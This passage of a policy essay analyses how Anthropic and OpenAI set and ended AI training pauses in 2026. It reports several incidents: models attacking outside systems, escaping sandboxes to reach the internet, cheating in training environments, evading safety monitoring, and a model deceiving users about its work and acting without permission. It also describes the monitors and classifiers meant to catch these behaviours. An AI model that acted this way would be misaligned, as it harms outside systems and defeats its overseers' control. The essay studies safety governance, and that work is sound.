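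It was less clear how to achieve alignment. Karnofsky writes that nobody knows how large the risks from misaligned superintelligent systems are, and that some may appear only in systems too advanced to study beforehand. He adds that much of the research is exploratory. It might succeed, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, or it might leave developers making an educated guess.

He reports three effects of such targets. The first was a loss of urgency. Work towards ASL-3 had been fast and focused, but the goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract".

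The second was that Anthropic had only poor projects to choose from. It could try long shots that might produce extremely strong protection but would probably waste resources. Or it could improve security a little at a time and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon, either because a government ordered a pause or because AI progress slowed. This incremental approach is close to the waiting that the simple model of a paused company predicts when each unit of safety work adds very little to the chance of resuming. Karnofsky also spent a year persuading his colleagues to change the policy, which was something like lobbying with his own employer as the gatekeeper.

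### Pressure on risk assessments

The third effect was that Anthropic had an incentive to misjudge its models. If it declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, it would have had to pause or slow down alone, which Karnofsky thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, though someone under this pressure might not notice one.

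The pressure was especially dangerous because the evidence was often unclear. By 2025 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It activated ASL-3 as a precaution. More than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

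In this zone, the cost of admitting a danger can determine how evaluators read the evidence. Suppose they estimate a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means switching on safeguards that cost $50 million, they can easily say they can't rule it out. If it means a pause that costs $20 billion, they will come under pressure to look for reasons to lower their estimate to 5%, even though the evidence is the same.

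Anthropic's record fits this pattern. In May 2025 it acted on a danger it couldn't rule out, and the safeguards it needed were nearly ready. It then faced a harder judgment over AI R&D-4, its threshold for models that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher. In February 2026, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic wrote that ruling out this threshold was "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it.

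But crossing AI R&D-4 would not have forced a pause. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned models. Anthropic had promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its more capable new models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day. So Anthropic did work similar to what crossing the threshold would have required, even though it denied that the model had crossed it. It could not have done this if the threshold had required safeguards that nobody could build.

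| Target | What it asked for | Could Anthropic meet it in time? | What Karnofsky reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 against misuse | Resistance to persistent jailbreak attempts | Yes, with great effort | Urgency, and cooperation between many teams |
| ASL-3 security, looser reading | Protection that leaves out skilled insiders | Yes, probably without the main new measure | More capacity, possibly spent too narrowly |
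| ASL-3 security, stricter reading | Protection against skilled insiders too | No | Confusion about the goal |
| ASL-4 and above | Protection against state-backed attackers | No | Lost urgency, long shots or small steps, pressure on risk assessments |

### Ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky concludes that a public target works best as a forcing function when it is "ambitious but achievable". Missing it should be embarrassing, and people should believe they can meet it. He adds that the target should be worth reaching even if circumstances change, since a company may otherwise work very hard on the wrong thing.

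The old targets were set by asking instead what safeguards would keep the risk low. When Karnofsky helped promote this approach in 2023, he expected companies to push back on anything they couldn't do. He also thought that some goals that looked impossible might turn out to be possible, and that companies could start working towards the rest and "figure something out" later. He didn't expect people to treat the targets as hard commitments that would be very difficult to revise.

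He compares the choice to running a 5K, where he runs faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record. This agrees with Locke and Latham's finding that a difficult goal raises people's performance only if they can reach it. His experience at Anthropic is weaker evidence than theirs, but it comes from the kind of organization that an AI pause would affect.

The analogy works only if every improvement counts. A runner who takes ten seconds off a personal record has done better, whatever the world record is. Karnofsky thinks AI safety is like this, and says he doesn't see the world as facing near-certain disaster unless developers adopt dramatically better measures. Scher and colleagues do see it roughly that way. If they are right, a developer that achieved twice as much on safety as it did last year could still build a system that nobody could control.

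Karnofsky's solution is also easier to apply to a company's plans than to an exit condition. He says the old policy tried to recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, provide a framework for assessing risk, and motivate Anthropic, all at once. Version 3.0 separates these aims, so Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, regular Risk Reports on its own models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it thinks it can reach. The revision also dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did, so missing a Roadmap goal does not require Anthropic to stop.

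A gatekeeper could make the same separation during a pause by setting interim goals that developers can reach. But it would still need to choose the exit condition based on what is safe, not on what motivates developers.

### Other explanations

Anthropic's targets differed in how clearly they were defined as well as in how achievable they were. ASL-3 came with published criteria and a plan, while ASL-4 was mostly undefined. People may have lost urgency because nobody had told them what to do. Anthropic says it left the higher tiers largely undefined on purpose, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

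Vagueness probably isn't the whole explanation, because staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required and the company still made a concerted effort to meet it. Vagueness is also hard to separate from difficulty, since a developer that doesn't know how to achieve something will struggle to write detailed instructions for it. Anthropic could have invented a definition of ASL-4 that was easy to meet, but says this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. It avoided box-ticking in this respect, but did so by withdrawing the distant target.

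A more serious difficulty is that the distant targets bound Anthropic alone. Karnofsky thought they were hard to meet, and also that stopping to meet them would be a mistake while competitors carried on. He says a slowdown might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. A company whose leaders think a rule is wrong will probably prepare for it half-heartedly, even if they know exactly how to comply. This reason for losing interest would be much weaker in a pause that covered every developer.

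Staff may also have doubted that the rule would last. Karnofsky, the main adviser on the policy, began pushing for the revision in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. He was therefore already trying to remove the ASL-4 requirement by the time the company could give it full attention. Firms that expect a government to abandon a rule have reason to delay investing, and Anthropic's employees could have reasoned the same way. The lack of urgency may therefore have come as much from doubt that Anthropic would keep the requirement as from the belief that it couldn't be met.

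Distance in time seems to explain less. Anthropic activated ASL-3 about 20 months after it published its first policy, and in early 2026 its leaders thought it might need ASL-4 within 24 months. So the two targets were about equally far off when people could first have started preparing for them. But Karnofsky may have been describing mainly the last few months before the deadline when he called ASL-3 urgent, and ASL-4 never reached that stage.

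Any rule that takes a lot of money or time to meet could pressure a developer to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. If Anthropic had known exactly how to build ASL-4 safeguards but needed three years and $30 billion, its evaluators would have had nearly as strong a reason to find that models had not crossed the threshold. The pressure depends on how much money and time the developer would have to spend after admitting the danger. An achievable criterion limits both, because the developer can estimate them in advance, while an aspirational criterion sets no limit.

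Thresholds can also be hard to apply when little depends on them. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, after it had dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. Under the July version, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace the same, because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Crossing it still has consequences, such as outside review of Risk Reports with significant redactions, so Anthropic may still face some pressure to set it high. But fear of a pause can't be the only reason Anthropic finds the threshold hard to define.

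Karnofsky's other observation was that people wanted to say their safeguards were on track. This is more relevant to a pause, because a paused developer has more to gain by overstating its safeguards than by denying that its models are dangerous. It suggests that even staff who care about safety would find it hard to judge fairly whether they had met the conditions for resuming development.

### What the Roadmap has produced

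Anthropic chose the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap for being achievable. While drafting it, staff asked who each goal would have to involve, whether those people thought they could do it, and whether the company might later wish it had spent the effort elsewhere. Anthropic (2026) says it may change the goals, but will try to avoid weakening them "simply because we can't execute".

Some of Karnofsky's colleagues doubted that such goals would be as powerful as the old commitments. He replies that the old policy was powerful mostly because everyone knew leadership had publicly backed a goal, and that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and bad performance reviews are still strong incentives. He calls this an open question.

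| Goal | Target date | Record by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29; no follow-up goal |
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Study an extremely secure research environment | May 15, 2026, later September 30 | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
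| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Counted as met on July 8 |
| Beat the bug bounties at finding jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Met early, on October 6 |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Met in part, then retired |
| Complete most of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added |
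| Investigate misuse automatically | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | Open |

Anthropic therefore met most of the goals that had come due, usually on time. This is a good record, but Anthropic chose the goals and graded itself. Before it started, it was already "highly confident" of reaching the first two. Some goals were almost impossible to fail. One gave the company six weeks after the report on customers' data to either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and it announced that it wouldn't. A new goal for January 2027 is to publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

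The red-teaming goal was a better test of Karnofsky's idea. Anthropic described it as a research problem, was only moderately confident of success, and stated in advance what comparison it would make. It finished the work almost three months early.

The security goals suggest that Anthropic learned from the old policy. It had worried about neglecting routine work, and one goal is now to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of small improvements. In May it delayed one of the moonshots to put more resources into that list. However, it says that security depends on the weakest link. If an attacker can find any gap, the improvements left undone could matter more than the completed ones.

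The delayed project is perhaps the most useful evidence on how to approach a distant target. Anthropic wanted to know what its work would look like under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside world. In May its staff doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. They kept the smaller goal of finding out what would be needed and how much it would cost, and built prototypes to measure the loss in productivity. By October, Anthropic planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". Under the old policy, this kind of work had seemed unlikely to succeed. Once staff had a first step they could complete, they took it, and their view of what was feasible seems to have changed. They left the physical security for later, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it can now keep out the strongest state attackers.

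Alignment fared worse. The Roadmap's only alignment goal was to ensure that Anthropic's Claude models behave in line with a public document called their constitution. Anthropic kept the document up to date, regularly assessed its models against it, and used methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its behavior. It also checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had promised to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, partly by trying its methods on deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic says it did this less extensively than intended, but gives no reason.

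In October Anthropic retired the goal while it considers "which goals are most effective for alignment". That left the Roadmap with dated goals for security, misuse and policy but none for alignment. Anthropic kept a promise to publish updates to the constitution within 90 days of releasing or internally using models trained on them. Most of its research was never on the Roadmap, so retiring the goal doesn't mean it stopped studying alignment. But the change does show how a company looking for goals that are both ambitious and achievable may find them more easily in areas other than alignment.

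Anthropic could meet every one of those goals and still fall short of what it recommends for the industry. It thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. For that stage, it recommends in version 3.4 of its policy that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that even attackers backed by leading states could not use them to cause one. Anthropic lists its own plans alongside this recommendation, most of them taken from the Roadmap, and adds that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

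## What OpenAI and Anthropic did to end their training pauses in 2026

Anthropic kept training new models while it worked towards the targets in its scaling policy. But in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their training after safety incidents, though nobody had ordered them to. Each company set its own conditions for restarting and judged for itself when it had met them.

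Most of the work OpenAI and Anthropic stopped was reinforcement learning. A model often runs code or uses software tools at this stage, so it can do damage before its developer releases it.

### OpenAI's August restart

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller-scale training continued, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that the pause was narrower than the word might suggest.

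OpenAI set new security requirements for this research. Code written by a model had to run in a better-isolated test environment (a sandbox). OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaching one component would not be enough to reach the internet, and it was investing in automated attacks by its own models to test these defences.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which had focused on the runs it considered riskiest. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

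Engineers broadly knew how to do this work, which may have made it easier for OpenAI to admit how dangerous its next model was. At Anthropic, Karnofsky had felt strong pressure to find that models had *not* crossed a threshold when the safeguards were out of reach. On August 7, OpenAI said that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. Only weeks later, by September 1, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

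The evidence was also unusually clear, because Astra got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known software flaws. The US government seems to have had no formal say. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI said on August 18 that it would hold its largest run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run ten days later. *Path to Astra* says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then. Smaller runs were supposed to help provide the evidence, but the paper doesn't report what they showed about alignment.

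In one test of Astra, OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. This is encouraging, but the large run OpenAI had held back was for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI met the alignment part of its condition or mainly the security part, which was much easier to specify.

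### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though it says the figure varies substantially between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it. If a training run costs $100 million, and $60 million of that is spent running the model through its tasks, monitoring all of the inference would add $12 million, or 12% of the cost of the run.

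The work continues after the restart because the company also has to monitor later runs. A company that only wanted to look careful for two weeks could have chosen a less demanding measure. OpenAI did not say how much the engineering work cost, but said the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI gave safety and alignment work first access to the secured environments. A gatekeeper could easily apply the same rule in a larger pause, letting alignment researchers regain access to their models first.

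Deciding separately for each workload probably also helped. If a condition lets every team resume at once, each team can leave the work of meeting it to others, just as rival companies might leave alignment research to each other. At OpenAI, many workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard, so a team that wanted to resume a workload had its own reason to secure it.

It is harder to say how much of this work the pause caused. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it would have needed better security for Astra anyway. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also increased the computing power it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act. OpenAI did not present this increase as a condition for restarting.

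### Anthropic's paused environments

Anthropic stopped less of its training than OpenAI did. It paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks because its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A training environment is a set of tasks and the rules for rewarding a model. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause.

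During those weeks Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape an environment, designed to avoid teaching models how to evade it. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, and others needed an updated classifier. Like OpenAI, Anthropic let easier cases restart without waiting for the hardest ones.

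Anthropic also resumed outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, after asking the testers to adopt new rules. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that the company hadn't finished its own review of the incidents and was only planning an independent review with METR. Anthropic had fixed some obvious faults, but it did not require itself to fully understand why its models had behaved as they did before restarting the tests.

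Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a campaign that began in early April, before it knew about the incidents, although ITPro presents the transfer as part of its response to them. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic set "strict exit criteria" for each team to meet before returning to its usual work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

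These criteria were small-scale exit conditions. Staff who wanted to go back to building products had to finish the security work first, and they mostly did so within a few months. Anthropic didn't publish the criteria in its August post, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were.

Anthropic says the campaign overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. By then, most teams had met their exit criteria. They may have done so conscientiously, but the campaign had not covered the evaluations where the failure happened.

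Anthropic had already stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month in April while it rebuilt its system for reviewing them. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and required staff to certify each repaired one before using it in another training run.

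Anthropic later tested what could happen without such checks. It trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's publicly available models misbehaved as much. Certifying environments is an achievable requirement, and this experiment is evidence that it matters for alignment. Anthropic cautions that cheating during training is only one cause of misalignment.

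The requirement still depended on people applying it properly, and some reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The reviewers may have had too many warnings to deal with, but we would also expect this mistake if people had to clear a queue before their colleagues could continue. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss. OpenAI's 30-minute rule guards against the same mistake, because staff who are still unsure are supposed to stop the run.

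### OpenAI's second pause

Another incident followed 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. On September 20, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models on October 1.

OpenAI prepared for this restart by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some of them reached the live internet. They found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it found and reported the software flaws to those responsible for the software.

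It also barred internet access during training, according to The Straits Times. In August it had described controls to isolate "higher-risk and untrusted workloads" from the internet, which required staff to judge which workloads qualified. A general ban is stricter and requires less judgment from staff.

An attack by capable agents is a better test than a checklist because the agents may find problems that nobody thought to list. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes may exist.

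| Paused work | Published condition or preparation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | More evidence of alignment, and stricter safety and security requirements | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | New classifier, with manual review for some | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 |
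| OpenAI's most capable models | Attacks by AI agents, repairs and no internet access | 11 days |

### Testing for box-ticking

The September incident is the strongest evidence that OpenAI had met its August condition without becoming safe enough. METR and Redwood Research, another organization that evaluates AI safety, provided further evidence on October 22. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had restarted training three weeks before October 22, so its restart did not depend on their approval.

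But a company can make a configuration error despite a serious effort, and OpenAI had said in August that it had only "started implementing" some of its stronger requirements. After the error, it stopped training again and adopted a stricter rule. A company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to do this. It seems more likely that OpenAI mistakenly thought it had done enough in August. An outside gatekeeper might have missed the error too, but would have had less to gain from an early restart.

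Anthropic's tests had a different weakness. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A model could therefore have passed an exit condition based on those audits and still caused the incidents, even if everyone had applied the condition honestly. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviors it missed, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules. These should catch the same failure if it recurs, but Anthropic says the most worrying behaviors are still difficult to identify before release.

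### An alignment test that a model failed

In late September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. The Journal also reported that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

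This was a condition for releasing a model, and OpenAI said the case was separate from the September pause. It is still useful evidence because a developer applied an alignment test and accepted an unwelcome result. OpenAI could apply the test because it compared particular behaviors in the model and its predecessor, instead of asking whether anyone had solved alignment. The standard also looked achievable, since GPT-6 Astra had already done better.

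Even so, OpenAI missed it. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date" and emphasized how well the model stayed within its authorized scope. The next version lost some of this improvement. Developers may therefore know how to make one model better aligned without knowing how to keep the improvement in the next. If so, they will find it harder to promise a date for meeting an alignment criterion than for installing a security control, even when both look achievable.

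OpenAI plans to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model and use it for future models. The company therefore lost fairly little by failing the test, since it could reuse much of its work and GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated holding the model back as normal business because users would not have liked it, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason. A failed test would be much harder to accept if it kept the whole company from training.

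A new model can also cause more harm than the last one even if it exceeds its authority at the same rate. If both do so in one task out of 10,000, but customers give the newer model ten times as many tasks, it will exceed its authority ten times as often. Its greater abilities could also make each case more harmful. A gatekeeper who compares each model with the last would therefore have to raise the standard as models became more capable.

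### Documents before training continues

OpenAI proposed a more general condition on September 28, while its most capable models were still paused. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges as AI becomes more capable.

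The proposal combines an achievable criterion with an aspirational goal. Developers would have to document their safeguards, which they already know how to do. They would also work toward safety cases as rigorous as an aircraft manufacturer's. They can't write these yet, but OpenAI would let them resume training before they can.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in more detail. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models can tell that they are being tested, and set "blocking thresholds" for this. They should also attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, keep records that nobody can alter, and use live monitoring that can automatically pause a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply when employees use a finished model or when the company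 releases it.

Documentation can turn into box-ticking more easily than a test attack on the safeguards by capable agents, because a team can describe every safeguard without discovering that one doesn't work. Documentation can also help, as it did when Anthropic's ASL-3 report revealed where the company's defences were weakest. Much depends on whether the person reading the documents can refuse to let the run continue.

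OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, that it has "introduced new processes such as safety cases". Seven weeks earlier, safety cases were still something to build towards. OpenAI may have made quick progress, or it may now use the term for less rigorous documents. Using a term more loosely can make an aspirational goal achievable without anyone solving the original problem.

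The November post also says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. A group of OpenAI's safety advisers may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI has therefore added steps and reviewers since August, but its own organization still makes the decisions.

### Conditions set in November

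Anthropic announced another delay on November 30, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the next generation would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He says no incident prompted the delay. The passage gives a minimum length for the delay but no test for whether Anthropic has met the higher standard.

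Anthropic is nevertheless moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of others had already moved, and that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were.

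Moving employees to alignment work may matter more than the six-week delay. Lifland's group expects such a delay to set back dangerous capabilities by only a few days if other research continues, but less of that research will happen if the people who do it are working on alignment. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also supports moving them, because doing so reduces the work that competes with alignment research. However, Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could move the employees back before achieving much.

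On the same day, OpenAI proposed a condition for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model. This is a promising achievable criterion because better monitoring could reveal misalignment that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

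OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A developer that calculated its own score could have an incentive to choose a method that kept its next model below the threshold.

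OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies were applying similar standards. A shared rule would reduce this problem, but the proposal leaves open how to enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play. Amodei, by contrast, wants a qualified agency to set such thresholds and regulators to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk. His essay proposes no values for the thresholds, so a developer could not yet tell whether it knew how to meet the safety requirements attached to them.

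## How AI companies have rewritten, lobbied against or threatened to leave costly rules

OpenAI and Anthropic set the conditions for ending their own pauses in 2026, so neither had to ask anyone to relax them. A developer that wants to avoid a rule can rewrite it if the rule is its own, lobby against it if it is a law, or move elsewhere. If conditions that look impossible push effort away from safety work, developers should mostly do these things when they don't know how to comply. Anthropic's largest rewrite of its own rules fits that prediction, but much of the lobbying doesn't, because companies have fought rules they could have met. There is little evidence that AI developers have moved to avoid safety rules.

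### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its scaling policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI points out that version 3.0 of the policy removed this language, and with it the implied promise to pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The old policy required security good enough to stop state-backed thieves for more capable models, but the new one only recommends it. The rewrite weakened Anthropic's promises about future models but kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards.

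Anthropic also made promises that depend on its competitors. It aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar.

The old policy was conditional too, but GovAI explains that its default was stricter. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals didn't have similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what safeguards its rivals have. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a competitor can keep out state-backed hackers, but has no way to check. Without more evidence, Anthropic would have had to keep its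 strict security under the old policy, but it doesn't have to strengthen its security under the new one. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know how good its competitors' safeguards are, so this situation is probably common.

Anthropic can still choose to pause, and its change log says it added a sentence to the policy in April 2026 to make this clear. If it goes ahead with a model partly because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report explaining why. But the policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop, and Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, find it unclear whether the company would pause even if it couldn't provide the safeguards it still promises unconditionally.

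### Escape clauses

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which grew broader over time, according to GovAI. The first version of the policy, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, covered a much more ordinary situation, in which another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

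Mowshowitz thinks the second version still differed greatly from version 3.0, which replaced it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says Anthropic had presented the exception as being for emergencies, when a rival had already reached the dangerous threshold and Anthropic would add little extra risk. He reads version 3.0 as allowing Anthropic to reach the threshold first, even if the extra risk is large.

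OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a similar exception. The company may adjust its safeguards in an area such as cybersecurity if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

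These conditions are stricter than a general right to copy the worst competitor, but several developers could use such clauses at once. Suppose one company releases an unguarded model that creates a 2% annual risk of catastrophe. A second unguarded model adds only half a percentage point, because attackers already have one they can use, so the second company can argue that its contribution is small. If three more companies follow with the same argument, the total risk reaches 4%, twice the risk from the first model alone. A company that then restored its safeguards would reduce the risk by only half a point, so it would have little reason to go first.

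OpenAI's rule for stopping at the "Critical" level also gives the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But when it published the rule in April 2025, it had not written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI would therefore be setting its own condition for resuming development when it most wanted to continue.

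OpenAI's Preparedness Framework started to matter with Astra in August 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. But in the meantime, OpenAI applied tougher safeguards than before. A company that rewrites a rule just as it starts to matter may make it stricter, at least when engineers know how to do the extra work.

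### The argument over the broken promise

Anthropic's main defence of version 3.0 is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the more careful ones could no longer study how to make AI safe. Karnofsky adds that in the political climate of early 2026, a company that stopped alone to raise the alarm would look deluded and help its competitors attract money and staff. He also thinks the company winning the race would be the most credible one to propose ending it.

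Anthropic's other defence is that a promise nobody intends to keep distorts judgment, which Karnofsky says he saw in Anthropic's risk assessments. GovAI compares three options. Anthropic could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used its escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. Williams and Freund prefer the last option, though their first reaction to the new policy was negative.

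They still see a downside to dropping the promise to pause. Breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious. They doubt people would react as strongly if Anthropic called the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and released the model anyway. They are less worried about this than some critics because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

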